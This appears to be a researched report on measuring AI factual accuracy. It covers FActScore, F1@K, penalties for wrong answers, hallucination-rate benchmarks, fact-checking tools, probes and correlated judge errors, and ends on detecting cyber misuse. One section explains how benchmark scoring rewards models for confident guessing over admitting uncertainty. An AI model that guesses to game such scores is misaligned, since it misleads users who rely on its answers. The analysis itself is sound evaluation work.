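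A classifier's false-positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per exchange or per session. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of exchanges, and its errors are independent, a session of 50 exchanges has about a 5% chance of being interrupted. Alfano and colleagues therefore set their cut-offs by whole sessions. With the cut-offs fixed, their probe flagged 5.4% of the harmless sessions in their main test, which included many difficult cases, and 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions.

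Developers also disagree about which requests are harmless. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) warns that public test sets label unsafe content by inconsistent standards, which makes scores on them unreliable. In *PAM* (2025), the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored from 0.69 to 0.93 across seven such sets. Some of that spread comes from differences in difficulty, but a tool can also lose points for applying a sensible policy that differs from the labellers' own. A company choosing a classifier would learn more by testing it on a few thousand of its own users' messages, labelled according to the policy it intends to enforce.

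## What factual accuracy means and how it is scored

Although a company can write its own policy on which messages a classifier should flag, it can't decide which statements are true. It still has to decide what to measure, because people use the word "accurate" for four different properties.

Suppose a web server's manual describes one function as checking the length of every incoming message, but a programmer removed that check last year and nobody updated the manual. Someone now gives a model the manual and asks about the function.

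| Property | What a tester compares | An answer that passes | Why it fails another test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The statement and the world | From memory, the model correctly answers that the check is gone | The manual does not support this |
| Support | The statement and a chosen source | The model repeats the manual's description of the check | The description is false |
| Agreement | Several answers from the same model | The model describes the check in the same way ten times out of ten | All ten answers are false |
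| Calibration | The model's confidence and its share of right answers | The model makes 100 claims about the server with 70% confidence in each, and 70 are true | Thirty are false |

Whether it matters more that a claim is true or that a source supports it depends on the job. A lawyer who wants a summary of a witness statement needs it to match the statement, including any lies. Someone maintaining a server needs to know what its code actually does. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests the two separately. One part of the benchmark checks long answers against a document, and another checks short answers from memory against known facts.

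Disagreement between a model's answers is a useful warning that some are wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday. At least two had to be wrong, and all three were. Agreement is less informative, because similar answers can all be wrong. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model always answered 2 or 3, but the right answer is 1.

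Calibration describes a set of answers and can't show which of them are wrong. A model that assigned 70% confidence to every claim could pass the test in the table without helping anyone identify the 30 false ones. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that even under ideal conditions, a calibrated model that predicts text well will produce some falsehoods. A model can still avoid many of them by declining to answer.

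### Splitting an answer into claims

Most long answers are partly right, so testers split them into atomic claims, each small enough to be true or false by itself. Take this text: "OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its newest model, on 3 September 2026. With the source code to work from, it broke into a hardened browser in 29 hours, an astonishing result." A program might split it into six claims:

1. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026.
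2. GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's newest model.
3. It had the browser's source code.
4. It broke into a hardened browser.
5. The break-in took 29 hours.
6. The result was astonishing.

The claim that Astra is OpenAI's newest model was true in September but became false when GPT-6.2 Astra came out. A checker needs to know when someone wrote the text and whether to judge it by the facts of that day or of today. Cheng and colleagues avoid the problem in their memory test by using only facts that don't change or questions that specify a date.

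The claim "It broke into a hardened browser" doesn't name the model or mention that it had the source code. If only the name "GPT-6 Astra" is added, a checker could correctly mark the claim as true. But readers could still wrongly conclude that Astra managed the attack without the source code. The last claim is an opinion, which sources can't prove or disprove. The checker should leave it out, because counting it as unsupported would lower the score of an answer that contained no factual error.

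The score also depends on how finely the program splits the text. Without the opinion there are five claims, so a wrong release date would leave four out of five correct, or 80%. If the program had split the release and its date into separate claims, the same mistake would leave five out of six correct, or 83%.

Even a short question can lack context. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, used an automated system to write 6,000 difficult questions and revise the ambiguous ones. One draft asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, but many cases have, so the revised version specified a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Numerical answers also need a rule about precision. For a question about the energy content of coal coke, the expected answer was 24.8 million Btu per short ton, and an answer of 25 counted as partially correct.

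### FActScore and F1@K

The formula in *FActScore* (2023) is the share of an answer's atomic claims that a chosen source supports:

FActScore of an answer = supported claims ÷ all claims

An answer with 18 supported claims and 2 unsupported ones scores 18 ÷ 20, or 0.90. A model's overall score is the average of its scores on the questions it answers.

*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the method: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim is equally important, and the source doesn't contradict itself. The last assumption fails for the server if the source includes both the manual and the code. The second is a problem for the maintainer, who cares much more about the missing check than about the year the software was released.

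FActScore measures precision, so a model can raise its score by writing less. One safe sentence would earn 1.0, and a question that the model declines drops out of the average. F1@K, a measure from a benchmark called LongFact, also rewards an answer for containing enough facts. With S supported claims, N unsupported claims and K expected facts, the formulas are:

precision = S ÷ (S + N)

recall = S ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

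F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With 18 supported claims and 2 unsupported claims, precision is 18 ÷ 20, or 0.90. If K = 24, recall is 18 ÷ 24, or 0.75, and F1@K is 2 × 0.90 × 0.75 ÷ 1.65, or about 0.82. If no claim is supported, the score is zero.

The score depends heavily on K, which represents the answer length people want. The same answer would score about 0.95 with K = 18 and 0.43 with K = 64. In the LongFact results that *HalluLens* (2025) reproduces, GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 out of 100 with K = 64 but 66.4 with K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8, but scored only 73.5 with K = 64, evidently because its answers contained too few facts.

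Recall in this formula counts supported facts regardless of their importance, so an answer with 24 trivial facts would get full marks. For questions about images, Cheng and colleagues had people list the essential facts for each answer. A model passes only if it covers those facts and contradicts no known facts. In one case, a model described a mural with all four essential facts but said the artist's signature was white instead of black, and the whole answer failed. FActScore would have deducted 5% for one such mistake among 20 claims.

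This strict rule lowers scores considerably. Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts in 68.4% of its answers and avoided contradictions in 57.3%, but did both in only 46.1%. Failing the answer over the signature would be reasonable for a museum label but too harsh for someone who wanted to know what the mural depicted.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues trace false statements to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns from a huge amount of text. Even if all of that text were true, many facts in it would follow no pattern. For example, a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

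Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". When the question is someone's birthday, for example, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

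Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses on the other 40, it gets about 72 right and 28 wrong. If it declines to answer them, it gets 60 right and none wrong. The usual scoring counts only right answers, so guessing scores higher, about 72 to 60. Deducting a point for each wrong answer lowers the score for guessing to about 44, while the score for declining stays at 60.

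The right penalty depends on how sure a model should be before it answers. If a wrong answer costs m points and the chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is:

p − m(1 − p)

Declining scores zero, so answering pays only if p is greater than m ÷ (1 + m). To make the break-even point equal to a chosen confidence t, set t = m ÷ (1 + m) and solve for m:

m = t ÷ (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, and 90% gives a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues list the penalty for 75% as 2, but their formula makes it 3. They want test instructions to state the threshold so that a model can adjust how cautiously it answers. They also want mainstream tests of programming and mathematics to state it, because developers pay less attention to specialised tests of hallucination.

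Results from FACTS show that penalizing wrong answers can change which model ranks higher. On questions answered from memory, OpenAI's o3 was right 57.0% of the time and GPT-5 55.7%. But o3 declined to answer only 1.9% of the questions, while GPT-5 declined 13.3%, so o3 was wrong on about 41% and GPT-5 on about 31%. With one point added per correct answer and one subtracted per error, GPT-5 would lead by about 25 points to 16 per 100 questions.

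The main objection to penalizing wrong answers is that scores then depend on how readily a model answers as well as on its factual knowledge. For this reason, the research group Epoch AI began telling models in August 2026 that its test was "a guessing game, not a test" and that errors carried no penalty, as its *SimpleQA Verified* explains. Before the change, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%, so comparing their scores would have revealed little about which had more factual knowledge. Afterwards, the average share of questions declined by the models it retested fell from 15% to under 1%.

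Epoch AI's approach is better for measuring knowledge, and a penalty is better for predicting whether a user can rely on the answers. Kalai and colleagues' warning applies if developers train their models to do well on the guessing version. The choice of threshold is partly arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty depends on how much harm an error does, which varies by use, and that the labels "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" leave out the size of an error and partial uncertainty. A penalty can also give a useless model a good score. Jackson and colleagues deduct one point for each error, so a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth of the 36 they tested in 2025.

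### How often current models err

AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues' benchmark, has some of the most recent results. It covers law, health, software and other professional fields, and models answer from memory. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its "hallucination rate" has a narrower meaning than the name suggests:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partially correct + declined)

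The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to get fully right. The latest figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from which Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. In the table, the shares of wrong answers and the hallucination rates are calculated from the published accuracy and net scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
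|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 4.8 | About 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 43 | About 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, late 2026, harder version | 79% | 12% | 67 | About 57% |

Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score when the benchmark appeared, and Fable 5.2 has the best now. The share of wrong answers has fallen by more than half in about a year, although the questions have become harder. The hallucination rate has risen over the same period because newer models answer far more questions correctly but rarely decline the ones they can't. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported a hallucination rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5, which tends to answer even when uncertain.

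Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, giving wrong answers to 4% of the questions it doesn't get right. If a model with that rate got a hypothetical 60% of questions right, it would be wrong on 4% of the other 40%, or 1.6% of the total. Its net score would be about 58, below Fable 5.2's 67. With a penalty of nine points per error, it would score about 46 and Fable 5.2 would score −29, unless Fable 5.2 was told of the penalty and declined to answer more often. A low rate is not evidence of broad knowledge. In September, the lowest rate on the older version, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, according to Artificial Analysis.

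These scores also depend on who runs the test and which system is tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives Claude Mythos 5.1 a net score of 0.57 (equivalent to 57) on the public questions. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 a score of 43, although the two models have identical weights. Fable has stricter safeguards, and the questions and grading may also have differed. Some Claude models also pass certain questions to an older model. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 did this on 9% of the benchmark, so its score combines answers from two models.

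*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) tests how well models recall facts, using 1,000 short questions on subjects such as politics, art and sport. When it was released, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6 on a measure that combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those it attempted. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of the questions correctly, compared with about 46% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests. The test doesn't cover long answers or the use of documents and search. The way Epoch AI now runs it, it also doesn't measure whether a model declines to answer when it should.

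FACTS covers more kinds of work, but its published results date from December 2025, so current models probably do better. Gemini 3 Pro led with an average of 68.8%. It scored 83.8% with a search tool, 76.4% from memory, 69.0% on staying faithful to a document and 46.1% on questions about images. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark omits video and fast-changing information.

The document scores are also less certain than their margins of error of about two points suggest, because other AI models mark the answers. On 320 answers that people had also marked, the two judge models agreed with the people 72% and 76% of the time. People had accepted about four-fifths of these answers, so a judge that accepted everything would have agreed slightly more often while catching no errors. Cheng and colleagues sensibly chose their judges with a measure that gives equal weight to accepted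 and rejected answers. Even so, a gap of two or three points between models is weak evidence that one is more accurate.

All three benchmarks favour difficult questions. For the memory part of FACTS, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open-weight models all failed to answer. Fable 5.2's 12% error rate is therefore probably much higher than its error rate on everyday questions.

A model that usually gets an easy question right, such as simple arithmetic, may still get it wrong occasionally if asked a hundred times. Google DeepMind's test *Humanity's First Exam* therefore measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%, as Rojas reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (2026).

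## How automated fact-checking tools work

Benchmarks such as FACTS come with correct answers or source documents prepared in advance. Most of what a model writes has neither, so an automated fact-checker has to find its own evidence. Suppose a model writes this about Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with novices: "In 2025, researchers near Boston tested whether AI models help novices in the laboratory. They gave 153 people access to the models. Only four finished the three central tasks, which is a relief."

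The statement about access is false because only 77 of the 153 participants could use AI. The statement that only four finished is true of those 77 but not of all participants, since five of the other 76 also finished.

In 2024 Wei and colleagues published SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which researchers still compare later tools with. According to *HalluLens*, it originally combined OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with Google Search. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeepFact-Eval, a more recent system for checking long research reports written by AI.

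| Step | SAFE | DeepFact-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Split the text | Into atomic claims | Into sentences |
| Restore context | A model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone | The system draws context from the whole report |
| Choose what to check | It drops claims that seem irrelevant to the question | It takes sentences that make a verifiable claim |
| Search | Five Google searches per claim by default | Several searches, then detailed questions about each document, with further rounds if the evidence is thin |
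| Judge | A model compares the claim with short extracts from the search results | A model gives a verdict and its reasons, based on the documents |

### Splitting, context and selection

Splitting a sentence helps a checker find which part of it is wrong, but it can also change the meaning. *FineVerify* (2026) describes a question about an author nominated twice for a writing award. A model split this condition into two statements and lost the requirement of two nominations. The researchers found one such error in 30 sampled questions. Later steps can't catch the error if they receive only the pieces.

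It is also unclear how much splitting claims helps. *CREDENCE* (2026) cites an earlier system, ProgramFC, that became more accurate by dividing complex claims into smaller questions. But *MiniCheck* (2024) found no consistent gain across its tests, and splitting multiplied the cost by two to four. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that splitting has no natural stopping point. The claim that California and New York banned plastic bags contains a claim about California, which contains the claim that California exists.

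*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits a sentence only when it is complicated. It first maps the connections between the people, places and things in the sentence. If the map is simple, it checks the whole sentence. Otherwise it checks each connection separately, but still gives the judge the full sentence so that a bad split does less damage.

In the example, "Only four finished the three central tasks" needs context because it doesn't identify the group. The evidence refutes the claim if the tool adds "of the 153 people" but supports it if the tool adds "of the people with AI". The surrounding paragraph refers to the 153, so a tool that uses this context should mark the claim as false.

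Metropolitansky and Larson argue that missing context matters when adding it would change the verdict. They imagine a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith supports government regulation. If the claim is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker might rate it false after finding that he opposes regulation of AI. A checker can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. It might confirm the claim that someone called Miller "has been described as an architect" by finding a Miller who designs buildings, when the original sentence was about the architect of an immigration policy. Metropolitansky and Larson's tool, Claimify, puts any context it infers in brackets so that readers can see what it added. If it can't determine what a sentence means, it extracts no claims from it.

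The tool should also leave out the opinion "which is a relief". Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) criticised SAFE in *VERISCORE* for treating every claim as verifiable. SAFE does filter out irrelevant claims, but it sometimes removes relevant ones too. This error is permanent because the tool neither searches for evidence on a dropped claim nor gives it a verdict. When Wang and colleagues ran ElementCheck and SAFE with the same small model, ElementCheck gave verdicts on about 81% of the sentences it should have checked and SAFE on about 96%. A tool's report should therefore include the number of claims it did not check.

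### Searching for evidence

FActScore compared every claim with a single Wikipedia page. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure of this method on a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. The biography correctly named the director of one of his films, but FActScore counted the claim as unsupported because the director appears on the film's page and not on Flaherty's.

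SAFE runs five web searches per claim, which cover far more sources, but Zhao and colleagues found that many of the results were duplicates. Their tool, BAFE, looks for a Wikipedia page first and runs a single web search only if the page doesn't support the claim. They compared all three tools with human judgments of 786 claims from biographies.

| Tool | Agreement with people | Cost per response | Time per response |
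|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70% | $0.02 | Under 1 minute |
| SAFE | 84% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | 89% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

In the example, a short extract from search results might mention 153 participants and access to AI models in the same sentence without giving the size of each group. A judge given only that extract could accept the false claim. DeepFact-Eval's questions about each document are meant to find such missing details. For the trial's paper, one question could be how many people were in the AI group.

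If the search misses the right source, the best verdict the judge can reach is "not enough information". *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) measured how search affects accuracy by checking 293 claims twice with the same model. The tool first searched small collections of the evidence that human annotators had used, then searched either about 20 million Wikipedia passages or a large archive of web pages. Accuracy was 17 to 29 percentage points lower with the larger sources, depending on the set of claims.

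Searching again has had mixed results. Pavlíček and colleagues tried several methods that let the model ask follow-up questions, and none made up the loss. Their model was small, at 9 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have asked better questions. Wang and colleagues had better results when their tool rewrote the unresolved part of a sentence as a new claim and searched for that. The tool's recall of unsupported sentences rose from 16% to 52%, although its recall of supported ones fell from 95% to 89%. Giving the judge 20 search results instead of 10, without a second check, reduced its recall of unsupported sentences to 11%.

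The live web is harder to search than a fixed collection. In *FineVerify*, GPT-5-mini picked the right candidate answer 99.2% of the time on a benchmark with a fixed collection, but 89.0% on one that required live web searches. The questions also differed, so searching the live web may not explain the whole gap.

### Judging the evidence and correcting the text

A fact-checking tool can give the wrong verdict even when its judge has the right evidence. In the small collections, Pavlíček and colleagues' simplest method delivered the full evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The tool still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence should have settled, and the judge had all the evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases, the judge itself gave that answer. In the other 18, it gave a definite verdict, but the tool's safety rules overturned it.

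One of these claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge received a sentence saying that the holiday does honour them, and correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule then found no passage supporting the claim, so it rightly rejected that verdict but replaced it with "not enough information", which was also wrong.

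The verdicts were also unstable. When the researchers ran the same method twice on identical evidence, the judge changed its verdict on 20 of the 293 claims.

Some tools also rewrite false claims, and the rewrite can itself be wrong. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) distinguishes a later stage that passes on an error unchanged from one that detects the error but still fails to produce the right answer. In the example, a tool that corrected each claim separately might change 153 to 77 and four to nine, since nine people finished the tasks in all. The paragraph would then say that 77 people had access to AI and nine finished, which readers would take to mean nine of the 77. Changing only the first number would make both statements true. A tool that corrects text should therefore check the new paragraph as a whole, or flag the problem with its evidence and let a person rewrite it.

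*DeepResearchEval* (2026) notes that tools which only compare claims with their citations miss every uncited claim and can't detect a false source. Its own agent searches for outside evidence to check the whole report. This reduces dependence on any one source, but it won't help if most of the web repeats the same mistake.

### Asking the model again

A tool can look for signs of error without any outside source by asking the model the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measure of how much the answers differ in meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" therefore count as one answer. The formula is:

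semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Here c is a group of answers with the same meaning, P(c) is the probability that the model's answer falls into that group, and Σ means the sum over all the groups. If the tool doesn't have access to the model's probabilities, it can use each group's share of the answers instead.

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

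The entropy is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. If all ten answers agree, they form one group with a probability of 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30.

A score of 0.80 is a sign that the model's answers to the question may be unreliable, but it doesn't identify the right answer, which could belong to any of the three groups or to none. A score of 0 doesn't guarantee that the answer is true. If the model had learned from a garbled news story that all 153 people in the trial had access to AI, it might say so ten times out of ten. The entropy would be 0, just as it would be for ten true answers, because the formula doesn't check the answers against the facts.

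Farquhar and colleagues claim only to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For instance, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a different one. The method can also group answers incorrectly. When some answers gave the full date of a television service's launch and others only the year, it put them in separate groups and reported uncertainty even though the answers did not conflict.

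The researchers measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen right answer as more reliable than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning and counted every difference in wording. The models were from 2023 and included Llama 2. Some of their wrong answers were consistent errors, which the method was not designed to catch.

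Checking a whole paragraph takes extra steps. A model extracts each claim and writes questions that the claim would answer. The original model then answers each question three more times, and the tool measures how much those answers differ from one another and from the claim. This requires many more calls to the model, so it is too slow to run while a user waits for each sentence.

### Flagging invented names during writing

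*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes an activation probe that checks for invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, while the model is writing. The probe targets entities because they have a clear start and end in the text, whereas a claim is often complete only at the end of a sentence.

To make training data, the researchers had models write long, detailed answers. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity and labelled it as supported or not. The probe learned to predict these labels from the activations at each token. It gives each entity the score of its highest-scoring token, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.

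On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the simplest probe had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. A probe trained together with small additions to the model reached 0.90. Those additions can change how the model writes, so the researchers used a training penalty that kept its behaviour close to the original.

At a false positive rate of 10%, the stronger probe found about 70% of the invented entities. If a text contained 1,000 entities and 100 were invented, the probe would flag about 70 invented entities and 90 real ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever the probe's score was too high. They had to give up about half of the correct answers to reduce false ones meaningfully. They concluded that the probe was not ready for practical use.

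The training labels limit the probe's accuracy. When the researchers planted 904 errors in text based on Wikipedia, their labelling system found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the entities they had left unchanged. The probe is also weak at detecting false relationships between real things. In the example, the number 153 and the AI models are both part of the trial, and the mistake is connecting them, so there is no invented entity to flag.

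A probe trained on one model also worked on text from other models, usually with an AUC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on its own model's text. A user could therefore check another model's text by running it through an open model that has a probe, although probes on smaller models did worse on text from larger ones.

### Running code and checking proofs

A program can check some claims directly. If a model writes that 4 out of 77 is 5.2%, the program can do the division. This checks the arithmetic, but not whether four people finished the tasks or whether 77 had access to AI.

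Running a program tests only the inputs that someone tries. A function that a model writes to sort lists of numbers might work on 1,000 lists and still fail on an empty list or one with repeated numbers. A formal proof can cover every input. The programmer states the required property in a precise language, and a proof checker confirms that each step of the proof follows from the rules. Nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof, because the checker will reject a false step.

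The proof covers only the stated property, called the specification. If the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The programmer must also specify that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times, because the proof checker cannot detect a missing requirement.

A specification can also assume simpler conditions than those the program runs under. It is easy to prove that adding two ordinary whole numbers and dividing by two gives their average. But many programs store whole numbers in a format that can't go above 2,147,483,647. If both numbers are 2 billion, their sum is too large, and the program may return a wrong average even though the proof is correct.

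The weakest step is usually translating what someone wants into a formal statement. If a model writes both the specification and the proof, a person still has to read the specification, though it may be much shorter than the program. Most factual claims can't be translated at all, so a proof can't establish, for example, how many people finished a laboratory task in 2025.

### How researchers test the verifiers

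Researchers usually test a verifier by comparing its verdicts with human labels for the same claims, but people often disagree about the labels. Zhao and colleagues had three people label each claim in a set of biographies and used the majority's answer. The labelers' agreement was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Biographies are fairly easy to check, since most of their claims are about names, dates and jobs.

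Labels are less reliable for harder material. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks and used AI models to pick out 344 whose labels looked doubtful. Two people examined each of these and initially agreed on only 52.4%. After further review, the researchers decided that 117 labels were wrong and 159 examples were ambiguous, together about 16% of the collection. In one ambiguous case, a verifier treated "Red Devils" as a name for Manchester United, which is correct but not stated in the document.

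Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples moved MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, from second place to fifth among nine verifiers. MiniCheck was weakest on claims that required several steps of reasoning. Seo and colleagues also found that general models improved in almost every case when their instructions included nine worked examples. OpenAI's o1 model did best with these examples.

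Even experts often mislabel difficult claims. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with doctoral-level knowledge to check reports in their own fields, and hid 143 claims with known answers among the claims to be checked. The experts labelled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. The researchers had planted errors in 120 of them, so most of the experts' mistakes must have been accepting false claims.

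The experts did much better when they reviewed the verdicts and evidence of AI agents, reaching 90.9% accuracy after three rounds with increasingly strong agents. They didn't simply defer to the agents. In 13.3% of cases, an expert kept the right answer although the agent was wrong, and the agent misled them in only 2.8%. Huang and colleagues used this process to label the benchmark DeepFact-Bench. In the results below, every verifier ran on GPT-4.1, and precision and recall refer to finding supported claims.

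| Verifier | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher, a general research agent | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 76.4% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% | $1.16 |

About 60% of the claims were supported, so a tool that accepted every claim would have been more accurate than SAFE. SAFE rejected most of the true claims because short search extracts rarely contain enough evidence for a technical statement. GPT-Researcher made the opposite error, accepting almost every claim.

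DeepFact-Eval's lead is large, but the comparison favours it somewhat. The experts reviewed arguments from several agents, including DeepFact-Eval, so some of the final labels reflect evidence it found. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can fit a benchmark too closely to the systems involved. They also tested DeepFact-Eval on older benchmarks it had not helped to label, and its verdicts matched 84.6% of the labels on one and 82.0% on another. After examining the mismatches, they attributed many to faulty labels and raised their accuracy estimates to 94.7% and 93.0%. They apparently did not look for cases where the tool and the label were both wrong, so these estimates are probably a little high.

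Cost seriously limits the use of the best tools. At $1.16 per claim, checking a report with 200 claims would cost $232, compared with $42 if the claims were checked ten at a time. The cheaper method would get about 14 more claims wrong. A reader could reasonably use it for the whole report and save the expensive method for the most important claims.

### When the judge makes the same mistakes

All the tools that search for evidence use an AI model as the judge, often one similar to the model that wrote the text. If both models learned the same falsehood, or misread the evidence in the same way, the judge will approve the false claim. Suppose two judges each miss 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 4% of false claims. If the second judge misses half of the false claims that the first one misses, both will miss 10%.

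There is good evidence that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The overlap was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. It was also higher for more accurate models, so replacing two judges with more accurate ones may make the remaining mistakes more alike.

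Using a different kind of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for making decisions and found that both tended to make the same mistakes. Possible causes included reading instructions too literally and being reluctant to give top marks. Some of the shared "mistakes" may have been cases where the human raters disagreed with each other. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) adds that an internally consistent shared error leaves no contradiction for a checker to find.

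*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) reports more reassuring results. It examined cases where a GPT model and a Gemini model agreed with each other but not with the human label. When two people reviewed these cases, they sided with the models 71% of the time on one dataset and 87% on another. Shared disagreement with a label was therefore usually a sign that the label was wrong. However, the reviewers tended to favour whichever side had reported a hallucination, which may have helped the models.

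Huang and colleagues also had AI agents review one another's verdicts. Two of the agents ran the same DeepFact-Eval system on different OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. When either one reviewed the other's work, the result was more accurate than either alone, even though such similar agents were likely to share errors. The researchers concluded that review quality depended mainly on the evidence available. This fits the idea that similar models help each other most when they search separately, since one may find a source that the other missed.

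AI judges do not always favour models from their own family. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) used five models to check 400 answers about dental hygiene for hallucinations. Half the answers came from a Qwen model and half from a Granite model. The lowest rate of flags, 3.5%, came from a Granite judge assessing the Granite model. That judge was probably lenient rather than biased, because it flagged the Qwen model only slightly more often. The highest rate, 39%, came from GPT-6.1 Sol assessing the Qwen model. Because the rates vary so much, readers can learn little from a published hallucination rate unless they know which judge produced it.

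Errors shared by the models and the human labels are especially hard to find if researchers look only at disagreements. Seo and colleagues saved a great deal of work by not inspecting examples where all four of their models agreed with the human label. But if the label and all four models were wrong about the same claim, the wrong label stayed in the corrected benchmark. Checking a random sample of the agreed cases by hand would give an estimate of how often this happens.

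## Detecting cyber misuse without blocking defenders

A classifier cannot look up what a user intends. This is a bigger problem in cybersecurity than in biology, because few people have a good reason to ask how to spread a virus, while security staff regularly look for ways into their own systems and pay outsiders to do the same. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls the field "inherently dual use", since the abilities that help a team find and fix a flaw can also help an intruder exploit it.

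Models often fail to exploit flaws that testers have already pointed out to them, so O'Shei (2026) overstates the case in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* by arguing that finding a flaw takes exactly the same reasoning as writing an exploit for it. A developer can therefore let a model find flaws but block it from writing exploits. But defenders need exploits too, because a security team with a hundred reported flaws may have to try exploiting them to find out which ones to fix first.

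### One request from two people

Suppose a hospital's security officer and a thief who has stolen the hospital's staff list both show the list to a model.

| Message | Security officer | Thief |
|---|---|---|
| First | Asks which accounts would matter most if an outsider got into them | Asks the same question |
| Second | Asks how to explain the risk to the hospital's director | Asks which people on the list approve payments |
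| Third | Asks for a plan to protect the ten most important accounts | Asks when those people are usually on holiday |

The first messages are identical. The thief's later messages look more suspicious when read together, but each could have an innocent purpose. An auditor might ask who approves payments, and a firm the hospital hired to test its defences could send all three.

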